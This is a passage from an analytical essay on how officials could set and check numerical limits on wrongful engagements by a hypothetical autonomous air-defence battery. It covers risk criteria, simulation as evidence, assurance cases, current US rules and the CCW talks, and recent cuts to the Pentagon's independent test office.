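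Engineers can test every possible input to a small enough component. Ashmore calculates that a modest 32-core computer could, within a day, test all 134 million or so input combinations for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values. The battery's safety channel could be this small if its inputs were an aircraft's position on a grid with 256 steps along each of three axes, plus three yes-or-no facts, such as whether the radar tracked it from a friendly runway. Passing every test would show that the channel follows its rules for every input, with no need for an operational profile. The rules or the radar's position data could still be wrong.

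### The average of the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, is a compromise between the average and the single worst case. It is the average outcome in a chosen worst share of cases. Let N be the number of wrongful engagements in a campaign and α the worst share, here one tenth. The rule is

CVaR = min over t of {t + (1/α) × E[max(N − t, 0)]} ≤ limit,

where E means the average over all campaigns and over both possible failure rates. The minimum occurs when t marks the start of the worst share, so the formula adds to t the average amount by which the worst campaigns exceed it.

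For the battery, take t = 5. With the low failure rate, a campaign almost never has more than five wrongful engagements. With the high rate, which has a 10% probability, it has 20 on average, or 15 more than t. The formula gives

5 + (1/0.1) × 0.1 × 15 = 20.

The worst tenth of campaigns therefore average about 20 wrongful engagements. That average would be 1 if the rate were known to be 5 in a million, and about 1.2 if the rate were known to be at the ceiling. The battery fails any limit set near 1 or 1.2.

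This rule distinguishes between risks that a ceiling on the average treats alike. A battery with a known rate of 104 in a million has the same expected number of wrongful engagements as the original battery, 2.1 per campaign, but its worst tenth of campaigns averages only about 5. The rule still requires probabilities. If the analysts halve their doubt to 5%, the original battery's worst-tenth average drops from 20 to between 10 and 11.

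The result also depends on what share of campaigns counts as the worst. In the earlier example, a bad batch of transponders sends 200 failing aircraft into the zone in one campaign out of 100. The worst tenth of campaigns then averages one wrongful engagement, the same as if those aircraft arrived at random, because all the wrongful engagements fall within the worst tenth either way. The worst hundredth averages 10 with the bad batch and about 1.5 with random arrivals. A commander worried about rare disasters should therefore choose a small share, although there is less evidence about smaller shares.

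### As low as reasonably practicable, or no worse than a crew

British safety practice requires engineers to reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*. A rule of this kind is:

make every safety improvement unless its cost exceeds g × the harm it prevents,

where g is a factor greater than 1 that favours safety. No fixed failure rate is good enough under this rule. If blocking launches at diving aircraft takes two weeks of programming and prevents 0.1 expected wrongful engagements per campaign, the programme must do it, even though the battery's best estimate is already within the ceiling.

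The decision is harder when the improvement weakens the defence. Suppose the block also lets through attackers that destroy an average of 0.2 friendly aircraft per campaign. With g = 3, the rule would still require the block, even though it would lead to the loss of more aircraft than it saves. A factor above 1 makes sense when engineers weigh money against lives, but not when they weigh lives against other lives.

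Another option is to require that the weapon do no worse than people:

p(weapon) ≤ p(crew), for the same traffic.

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends comparing AI-enabled weapons with the available alternatives, including people, instead of testing them in isolation. This is a fair way to choose between two means of defending an airfield. If human crews fired on 50 friendly aircraft in a million, banning an autonomous battery that fired on 20 in a million would lead to more deaths, even though the battery misses its requirement.

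But the crews' failure rate also has to be estimated. If it were 50 in a million, estimating it to within 20% would take about 96 wrongful engagements, which means about 1.9 million demands. At one demand a minute, crews would spend some 32,000 hours in a simulator, where they would probably behave differently than in war. Matching the crews' average failure rate also does not account for the danger of many identical batteries failing together.

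With a hypothetical limit of 2 for the worst tenth and a crew rate of 50 in a million, the unrepaired battery fares as follows:

| Criterion | The battery's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, best estimate | 5 in a million | Passes |
| Ceiling, average over both rates | about 104 in a million | Fails |
| Severity and probability matrix | High risk | A senior official decides |
| No known failure | One known failing class | Fails until launches at it are blocked |
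| Average of the worst tenth | 20 per campaign | Fails |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Cheap repair available | Fails until repaired |
| No worse than crews, best estimate | 5 against 50 in a million | Passes |
| No worse than crews, average | 104 against 50 in a million | Fails |

### How much damage before someone stops it

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, proposes assessing a weapon by its *damage potential*, the damage it could do from when it starts to fail until a person can correct it. This depends on how heavily armed the weapon is, what targets it is armed against, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, its range and how long people need to intervene. He proposes that militaries also add up the damage potential of all identical weapons in operation.

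He compares two weapons that hunt enemy radars, a single-use munition and a reusable drone. They might have the same sensor and targeting software, and so make the same mistakes. But the munition can attack only one wrong target, while the drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

Scharre gives factors rather than a formula. For the battery, one could combine them as

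number of batteries × the smaller of (missiles loaded) and (launches per minute × minutes to intervene).

Suppose each battery holds 16 missiles and can launch six a minute, and its crew needs one minute to notice a mistake and stop it. One battery could make six wrongful launches, and ten batteries with the same fault could make 60. If the crews could not intervene, the total would be 160. If the software needed the crew's consent to continue after every two launches, the ten batteries could make at most 20 wrongful launches before a person checked what was happening.

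These figures are attractive mainly because none of them requires a failure probability. Scharre thinks testing can make accidents in complex systems rarer but never rule them out. He cites the F-22 fighter's first Pacific deployment, when all the onboard computers of eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. A limit on damage helps even when testing misses a fault like this.

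Such a limit can greatly improve the battery's results on other criteria. If the commander switches off the autonomous mode for the rest of the campaign after one wrongful engagement, the average number of such engagements in the worst tenth of campaigns drops from 20 to 1. The analysts don't need to know what the missed cause is, or even whether it exists.

However, the crew has to notice the mistake in time. Scharre warns that if a system acts much faster than people can react, their control over it may be an illusion. Limiting launches also carries a military risk, because a battery that pauses after two missiles may be overwhelmed in a large attack. And if we judge weapons only by the damage they could do, we can't distinguish one that fails every day from one that fails once in a century.

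Combining the rules is probably most sensible, as the fuze standard does by requiring both a maximum failure probability and two independent locks. For the battery, the officials could require the programme to block every known failing class, pass a large random test in the simulator, and cap the number of launches before a person reviews them. The block deals with known faults. The random test limits failures in ordinary traffic if the simulator and the profile are right, and the cap limits the harm if they are wrong.

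The programme could also field the battery in stages. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* quotes a proposal for "graded autonomy", in which a system gradually takes on riskier tasks without supervision, as junior doctors do. It also suggests that militaries may have to accept some risk of failure instead of insisting on precise figures, and make sure that systems fail without causing harm. In its first campaign, the battery could recommend launches while its crew made the decisions. If it judged 20,000 friendly aircraft correctly, the programme would have an upper bound of 150 failures per million demands, based on real wartime traffic. That bound is still 15 times the limit, but the programme would have obtained it without letting the battery fire on its own.

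### What the rules require now

Neither the American directive on autonomous weapons nor the law of war sets a numerical limit on wrongful engagements, and the latest international talks have not produced one.

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy. Test plans must set a standard that matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a more dangerous weapon needs stronger evidence. After the first operational tests, the military must test any further change to check that it has not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. It must also monitor whether changes in the weapon or its environment call for more tests.

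The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons provides for numerical limits in principle. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability," but no such thresholds appear to be public. The directive also requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes "appropriate" as a flexible term.

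Three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The battery could well be exempt from this review, because the directive exempts weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment rather than people and that operators supervise them. Supervision means that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is close to Scharre's criterion. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements. The deputy secretary can waive senior review for non-exempt weapons in cases of urgent military need.

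This version of the directive dates from January 2023, and the update ordered in June 2026 still seems to be pending. The order also requires annual reviews of the directive to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

The directive also requires a legal review of each weapon. Many other countries must conduct a similar review under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether a force can direct the weapon at a specific military target. A battery that fired at random would fail, but the law doesn't specify how many errors make a weapon indiscriminate. Legal review covers only part of the battery's requirement, because the law of war protects civil airliners but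 doesn't generally prohibit accidentally shooting down one's own fighters. The United States discloses how it conducts these reviews but not the reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders can't see what failure rates its lawyers have accepted.

In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate new rules. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

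*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. None of the drafts Løvold describes included a failure rate or a method for testing one.

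## Whether simulated probabilities are evidence or false confidence

A numerical limit on wrongful engagements would help only if someone could show that a weapon meets it. Risk researchers disagree about whether a simulated failure rate can show this. Some treat the rate as ordinary evidence with known weaknesses. Others think a simulated rate as low as 1 in 100,000 reassures people more than it informs them. Those in the middle would use simulation for narrower purposes and wouldn't base a decision on the rate alone.

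One question is useful for judging all of them: if the weapon were unsafe, would the simulated rate have come out differently? In terms of probability, a result E supports the claim that the weapon is safe if

P(E | safe) / P(E | unsafe)

is above 1, and the higher the ratio, the stronger the support. A fuel gauge that is stuck on "full" has a ratio of exactly 1, however finely someone has marked its scale.

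### The argument for a number

Officials who field the battery are acting as if its failure rate is low enough, whether or not they write the rate down. An explicit calculation at least lets a critic object that dead transponders will make up 1 demand in 500, not 1 in 10,000, and recalculate the failure rate. A verdict of "sufficient confidence" depends on the same kind of assumption but gives the critic no figure to correct. The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis defended probabilistic risk assessment in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004), but he wanted its results to inform decisions, not dictate them.

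Ashmore makes the case for software. The simplest method he describes is a long failure-free test, in which about 4.6 million clean runs support a failure probability of 1 in a million with 99% confidence. He doesn't put great faith in the exact figures, and he lists what they take for granted:

- The requirements are right.
- The test hardware behaves like the real hardware.
- The mix of tests resembles real use.
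- The program that marks the results can recognise a failure.

He suggests testing with several mixes if the right one is in doubt. This list is worth writing down because it includes most of the battery's problems and lets engineers look for evidence on each assumption separately.

Ashmore also warns that deliberate pessimism can misdirect effort. If analysts assume that the battery's main software always errs, the calculated risk depends only on the separate safety channel. All further work will then go into that channel, even if a cheap repair to the main software would prevent more wrongful engagements.

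### The argument that the number misleads

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

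Before *Challenger*, Shuttles had flown 24 times without such a loss. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the chance of a loss per flight was about 1 in 8, so the record could neither justify nor refute management's figure. The programme eventually flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles. The chance of two or more losses in that many missions would have been about one in a million under management's figure and 39% under the engineers'. The episode discredits management's figure, which had little connection to the evidence, but not numerical risk estimates in general, because the engineers' estimate was about right.

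John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues more generally in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can verify an extremely low failure rate through tests and models alone. Someone has to judge which differences between the test and reality matter, and no one can check those judgements to the same standard. Airliners are extremely reliable, but he attributes this largely to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from long service and past crashes. A new autonomous weapon has no such history, and accumulating it would take more warfare than anyone would want.

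Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the usual statistical model of software failure. It assumes that a program has the same chance of success on every run, which they consider unwarranted in most cases. With some faults, a program gets closer to failing the longer it runs correctly. If a program adds 1 to a counter each time it runs, and the counter overflows after 65,535, it will give 65,535 correct results and then fail. A program that mishandles leap days could run from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, or 35,040 hours, without failing, and then fail on 29 February.

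Air-defence software has failed in this way. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Scud, and 28 American soldiers died. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and its timekeeping error had grown too large. A simulator that restarts the battery for every demand would never reproduce such a fault. Engineers can fix the simulation by starting each demand after a random number of hours in operation, but only if they realise that running time matters. Daniels and Tudor's examples therefore count against careless sampling more than against sampling itself.

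Even a sound calculation can mislead when people repeat it without its conditions. The battery's analysts might report "5 wrongful engagements per million demands in the simulator, from the only failing class found so far, under the assumed profile." Someone shortens this to "5 per million" for a briefing slide, and a minister tells parliament that the battery is twice as safe as required. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) identifies this kind of decontextualised assurance as one of four problems in the programme for Ajax, a British armoured vehicle. The others include suppressed feedback and the sidelining of people's practical experience. Ajax isn't autonomous, but a battery's programme could easily have the same problems.

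In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term *probative blindness* for safety work that provides assurance even where none is warranted. They find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety practice. This is a serious criticism of simulated failure rates, but it applies equally to reviews, checklists and expert sign-offs, so officials who stop using numbers may still get unwarranted assurance from other sources.

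### What a clean simulation would reveal

Suppose the battery's real failure rate in war is 100 per million demands, ten times the limit. Whether a simulation would reveal this depends on the cause:

| Why the battery is unsafe | Expected failures in a million simulated demands |
|---|---|
| It fires on 1 in 5,000 airliners on the standard approach, which make up half of all traffic | 100 |
| Dead transponders are 20 times as common in war as in the assumed profile | 5 |
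| Real radar echoes confuse it, but simulated ones do not | 0 |
| Falling wreckage, which the simulator leaves out, confuses it | 0 |
| An error builds up over several days, but every simulated run starts afresh | 0 |

In the first case, the estimated failure rate would be high enough to make the problem obvious. In the second, the simulation would reveal the fault, but the estimated rate would meet the requirement. In the other three, the unsafe battery would get the same result as a perfect one.

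Now suppose that, before any simulation, officials think there is an 80% chance that the battery is safe. They give 10% to a fault that the simulator would reveal, as in the first row, and 10% to one that it can't, as in the last three. A battery with a hidden fault does exactly as well in the simulator as a safe one. After a million demands without a failure, the officials can practically rule out the visible fault, and the probability that the battery is safe rises to

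0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%.

A billion more clean demands would leave it at 89%. The simulation has provided real evidence, worth nine percentage points. False confidence comes from reading "at most 3 in a million, with 95% confidence" as a 95% chance that the battery is safe in war. This differs from the false confidence theorem's satellite example, in which poor measurements lower the computed risk, because here the mistake can occur even when the simulated data are excellent.

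Simulated probabilities are therefore evidence about faults the simulator can show, as their defenders argue, but the critics are right that they can give false confidence about other faults. How useful the simulated rate is depends on how much of the officials' doubt concerns each kind of fault, which they can't determine from the simulation.

### Whether test firings represent war

Live tests raise the same question. Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, describes a long dispute over them in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The United States tested its land-based intercontinental missiles by firing them from California across the Pacific, typically towards Kwajalein Atoll, but in a war with the Soviet Union the missiles would have flown north from silos in the American interior.

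Repeated firings showed how tightly the shots clustered, and engineers could correct the aim if the cluster lay to one side of the target. But critics doubted that a correction learned over the Pacific would work on a northern path, where the Earth's gravity varies differently. If it didn't, whole groups of missiles might miss in the same direction. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, told Congress in 1974 that nobody could know how accurate the missiles would be in a real war. Guidance specialists replied that the same physics applies in every direction and they understood gravity well enough to predict its effect.

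Better gravity measurements along the northern path could have settled this, because they would have come out differently if that path caused an error. The results of more Pacific firings would have been the same either way. For the same reason, the battery's programme would learn more about steep descents from a few radar measurements of diving aircraft than from another hundred live trials in level flight.

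MacKenzie also noticed a pattern in who trusted the accuracy figures, which he called the *certainty trough*. The people who produced the figures knew their weaknesses, and outsiders committed to rival weapons distrusted them. People in between, who relied on the figures but hadn't produced them, doubted them least. MacKenzie sketched this pattern largely from interviews rather than measuring it, but it suggests that a commander who asks how reliable the battery is should talk to the engineers who built the radar model as well as to the programme manager.

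### Narrower uses and assurance cases

Simulation is more reliable when nobody needs the absolute failure rate. If a search in simulation finds a failure, engineers can check it in a live trial, so a false alarm doesn't produce a false failure rate. Simulation can also help engineers choose the conditions for live trials by showing where two plausible radar models give different results.

Using a simulator to compare two designs is somewhat riskier. If it reports half the real failure rate for both, it still ranks them correctly. But its errors may differ between the designs, and an enemy's response can reverse the ranking, as it did for the battery's two software settings.

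An *assurance case* places such results in a structured, written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in safety-critical software, have developed a version called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers also record *defeaters*, or reasons a claim might be false, and either answer them or acknowledge the remaining doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that distinguishes a claim from its opposite. The ratio at the start of this section measures how well evidence does this.

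Part of a case for the repaired battery might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated battery fails at most 3 times per million demands | A million demands without a failure | The scoring software may overlook failures |
| The simulator matches reality closely enough | 300 live trials, each recreated in the simulator | None of the trials included jamming |
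| The assumed traffic resembles the war | Several profiles from separate experts | An enemy may create dangerous conditions on purpose |
| If any of this is wrong, the harm will be limited | The crew must review the situation after every two launches | The crew may approve the next launches too quickly |

The simulated rate supports only the first claim. If each of the first three claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85%, which is why the fourth claim matters. The table also keeps the caveats next to the number, which makes it harder to quote the number without them.

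An assurance case can still become a formality. The people who write it usually want the weapon approved, and they may resolve every counter-argument in favour of approval. If so, the case would look much the same for a dangerous battery as for a safe one. A reviewer should therefore ask whether any recorded doubt has led to a design change, a new test or a restriction on use.

### What military experts disagree about

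The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends combining extensive modelling and simulation with assurance cases, adversarial testing, and "live, virtual, and constructive" tests, which mix real equipment, people in simulators, and computer-generated forces. One reason it gives for new methods is that "black box" software may perform unpredictably in untested scenarios.

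Cummings, in her paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, puts much more weight on physical tests. She warns that militaries that test AI weapons only in simulation may never discover some of their faults, and she wants governments to share the cost of physical test ranges. Her evidence comes from crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023:

| Type of crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detections, such as braking for an obstacle that isn't there | 50% |
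| Unexpected actions by others | 33% |
| Missed detections | 10% |
| Planning mistakes | 7% |

According to Cummings, designers had anticipated only the last two types, which made up 17% of the crashes. The more troublesome types became apparent only after the cars were on real roads.

This is good evidence that deployment brings surprises, but it is less clear how much simulation was to blame. Cummings infers many of the false detections from cars being hit from behind, and some of those cars may have braked for a good reason. The shares also don't show how often the cars crashed. Still, developers had by then driven many test miles as well as running simulations, so a weapon tested only in simulation will probably bring more surprises than the cars did.

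Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force under President Biden, is more enthusiastic. In Defense News' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), he discusses Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones that will fight alongside crewed fighters. He argues that operators have to build trust in them over time, first in simulators and then in exercises. Simulators with pilots in the loop allow many more trials, and he says crews with the drones are beating crews without them and losing no crewed fighters. He worries that the Air Force will treat early setbacks in exercises as an excuse to retreat.

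These victories are evidence that the drones are useful and that pilots can work with them, but they provide almost no evidence about rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 demands has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 of them, so the pilots would trust a drone with that fault just as much. Kendall also recalls flying in an F-16 modified with AI, whose testers ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software before the next day's flight. This is a good way to improve software, but each adjustment produces a new version, to which the earlier flights apply less directly.

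The guidebook, Cummings and Kendall all support using both simulation and physical testing. They differ mainly in emphasis, partly because they have different purposes. Kendall wants pilots to accept the aircraft, while Cummings wants to find faults that its designers have not imagined. None claims that simulation alone can bound a weapon's failure rate in war.

### Who checks the number

A simulated rate is also weaker evidence if the people who produce it can choose which results to report. Suppose an unsafe battery has a 5% chance of passing a test that a safe one always passes. A pass is then 20 times as likely from a safe battery as from an unsafe one. But if the manufacturer can try ten versions of the scenario mix and report only a pass, an unsafe battery has about a 40% chance of getting one, assuming the ten results are independent. The ratio falls from 20 to about 2.5, although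 the reported result looks the same. An independent reviewer who sees all ten attempts can restore most of the lost evidential value.

For major American weapons, this reviewer is DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, which had repeatedly reported the delays to the F-35 simulator. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over inadequately tested weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the department's raw test data.

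Hegseth estimated that the cuts to DOT&E would save $300 million a year and said that the office's redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons. In a statement quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, the Pentagon said the decision would return DOT&E to its legal role as an oversight body and place greater trust in the armed services. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued to provide timely, rigorous and independent evaluations.

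The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that they thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of the contractor's work also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

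Some of the posts have been restored, and the civilian posts that GAO lists for January 2026 total 45. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but staff cuts weren't the only reason, since some programmes had ended or merged. Faster acquisition routes leave another gap. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route.

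GAO did not show that any particular weapon had become less safe, and much of its evidence comes from staff who had lost colleagues and taken on more work. But the loss of expertise would matter a great deal for a weapon like the battery. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps, and a reviewer who doesn't understand jamming is unlikely to notice that the simulator models it badly. An independent check is also meant to duplicate some work. If only the service that wants the battery examines its simulator, the simulator gets no review from anyone without a stake in the result.

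The pressure to move quickly extends to AI more generally. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Pentagon board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and a mandate to deploy leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of old barriers overdue, but argue that the department has not expanded its capacity for evaluation to match. They are mostly concerned with generative AI, which changes far more often than a missile battery's software.

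Outsiders can now check less too. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The department said this was to strengthen operational security. In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said more specifically that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports.

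In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports. They pointed out that the reports were all unclassified and that the law requires an unclassified version. POGO (2026) found that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the department's website on 17 August, and it has since posted its own copies. The Pentagon has also withheld GAO's latest annual review of the F-35. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) describes this as the first time that has happened in two decades of such reviews.

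DOT&E's reports also disappeared from the website after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tom Christie, who directed the office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He later favoured putting them back.

The security argument for secrecy has some merit, because an enemy who reads about the battery's known fault can exploit it, and AI makes it easier to work out such a fault from scattered reports. The argument is much weaker for documents that have been public for years, since a capable adversary will already have copies. It also doesn't justify hiding everything about a test. The department could publish how many trials it ran, how many failures it saw, who accredited the simulator and which assumptions remain unchecked, while keeping secret the conditions that trigger a failure.
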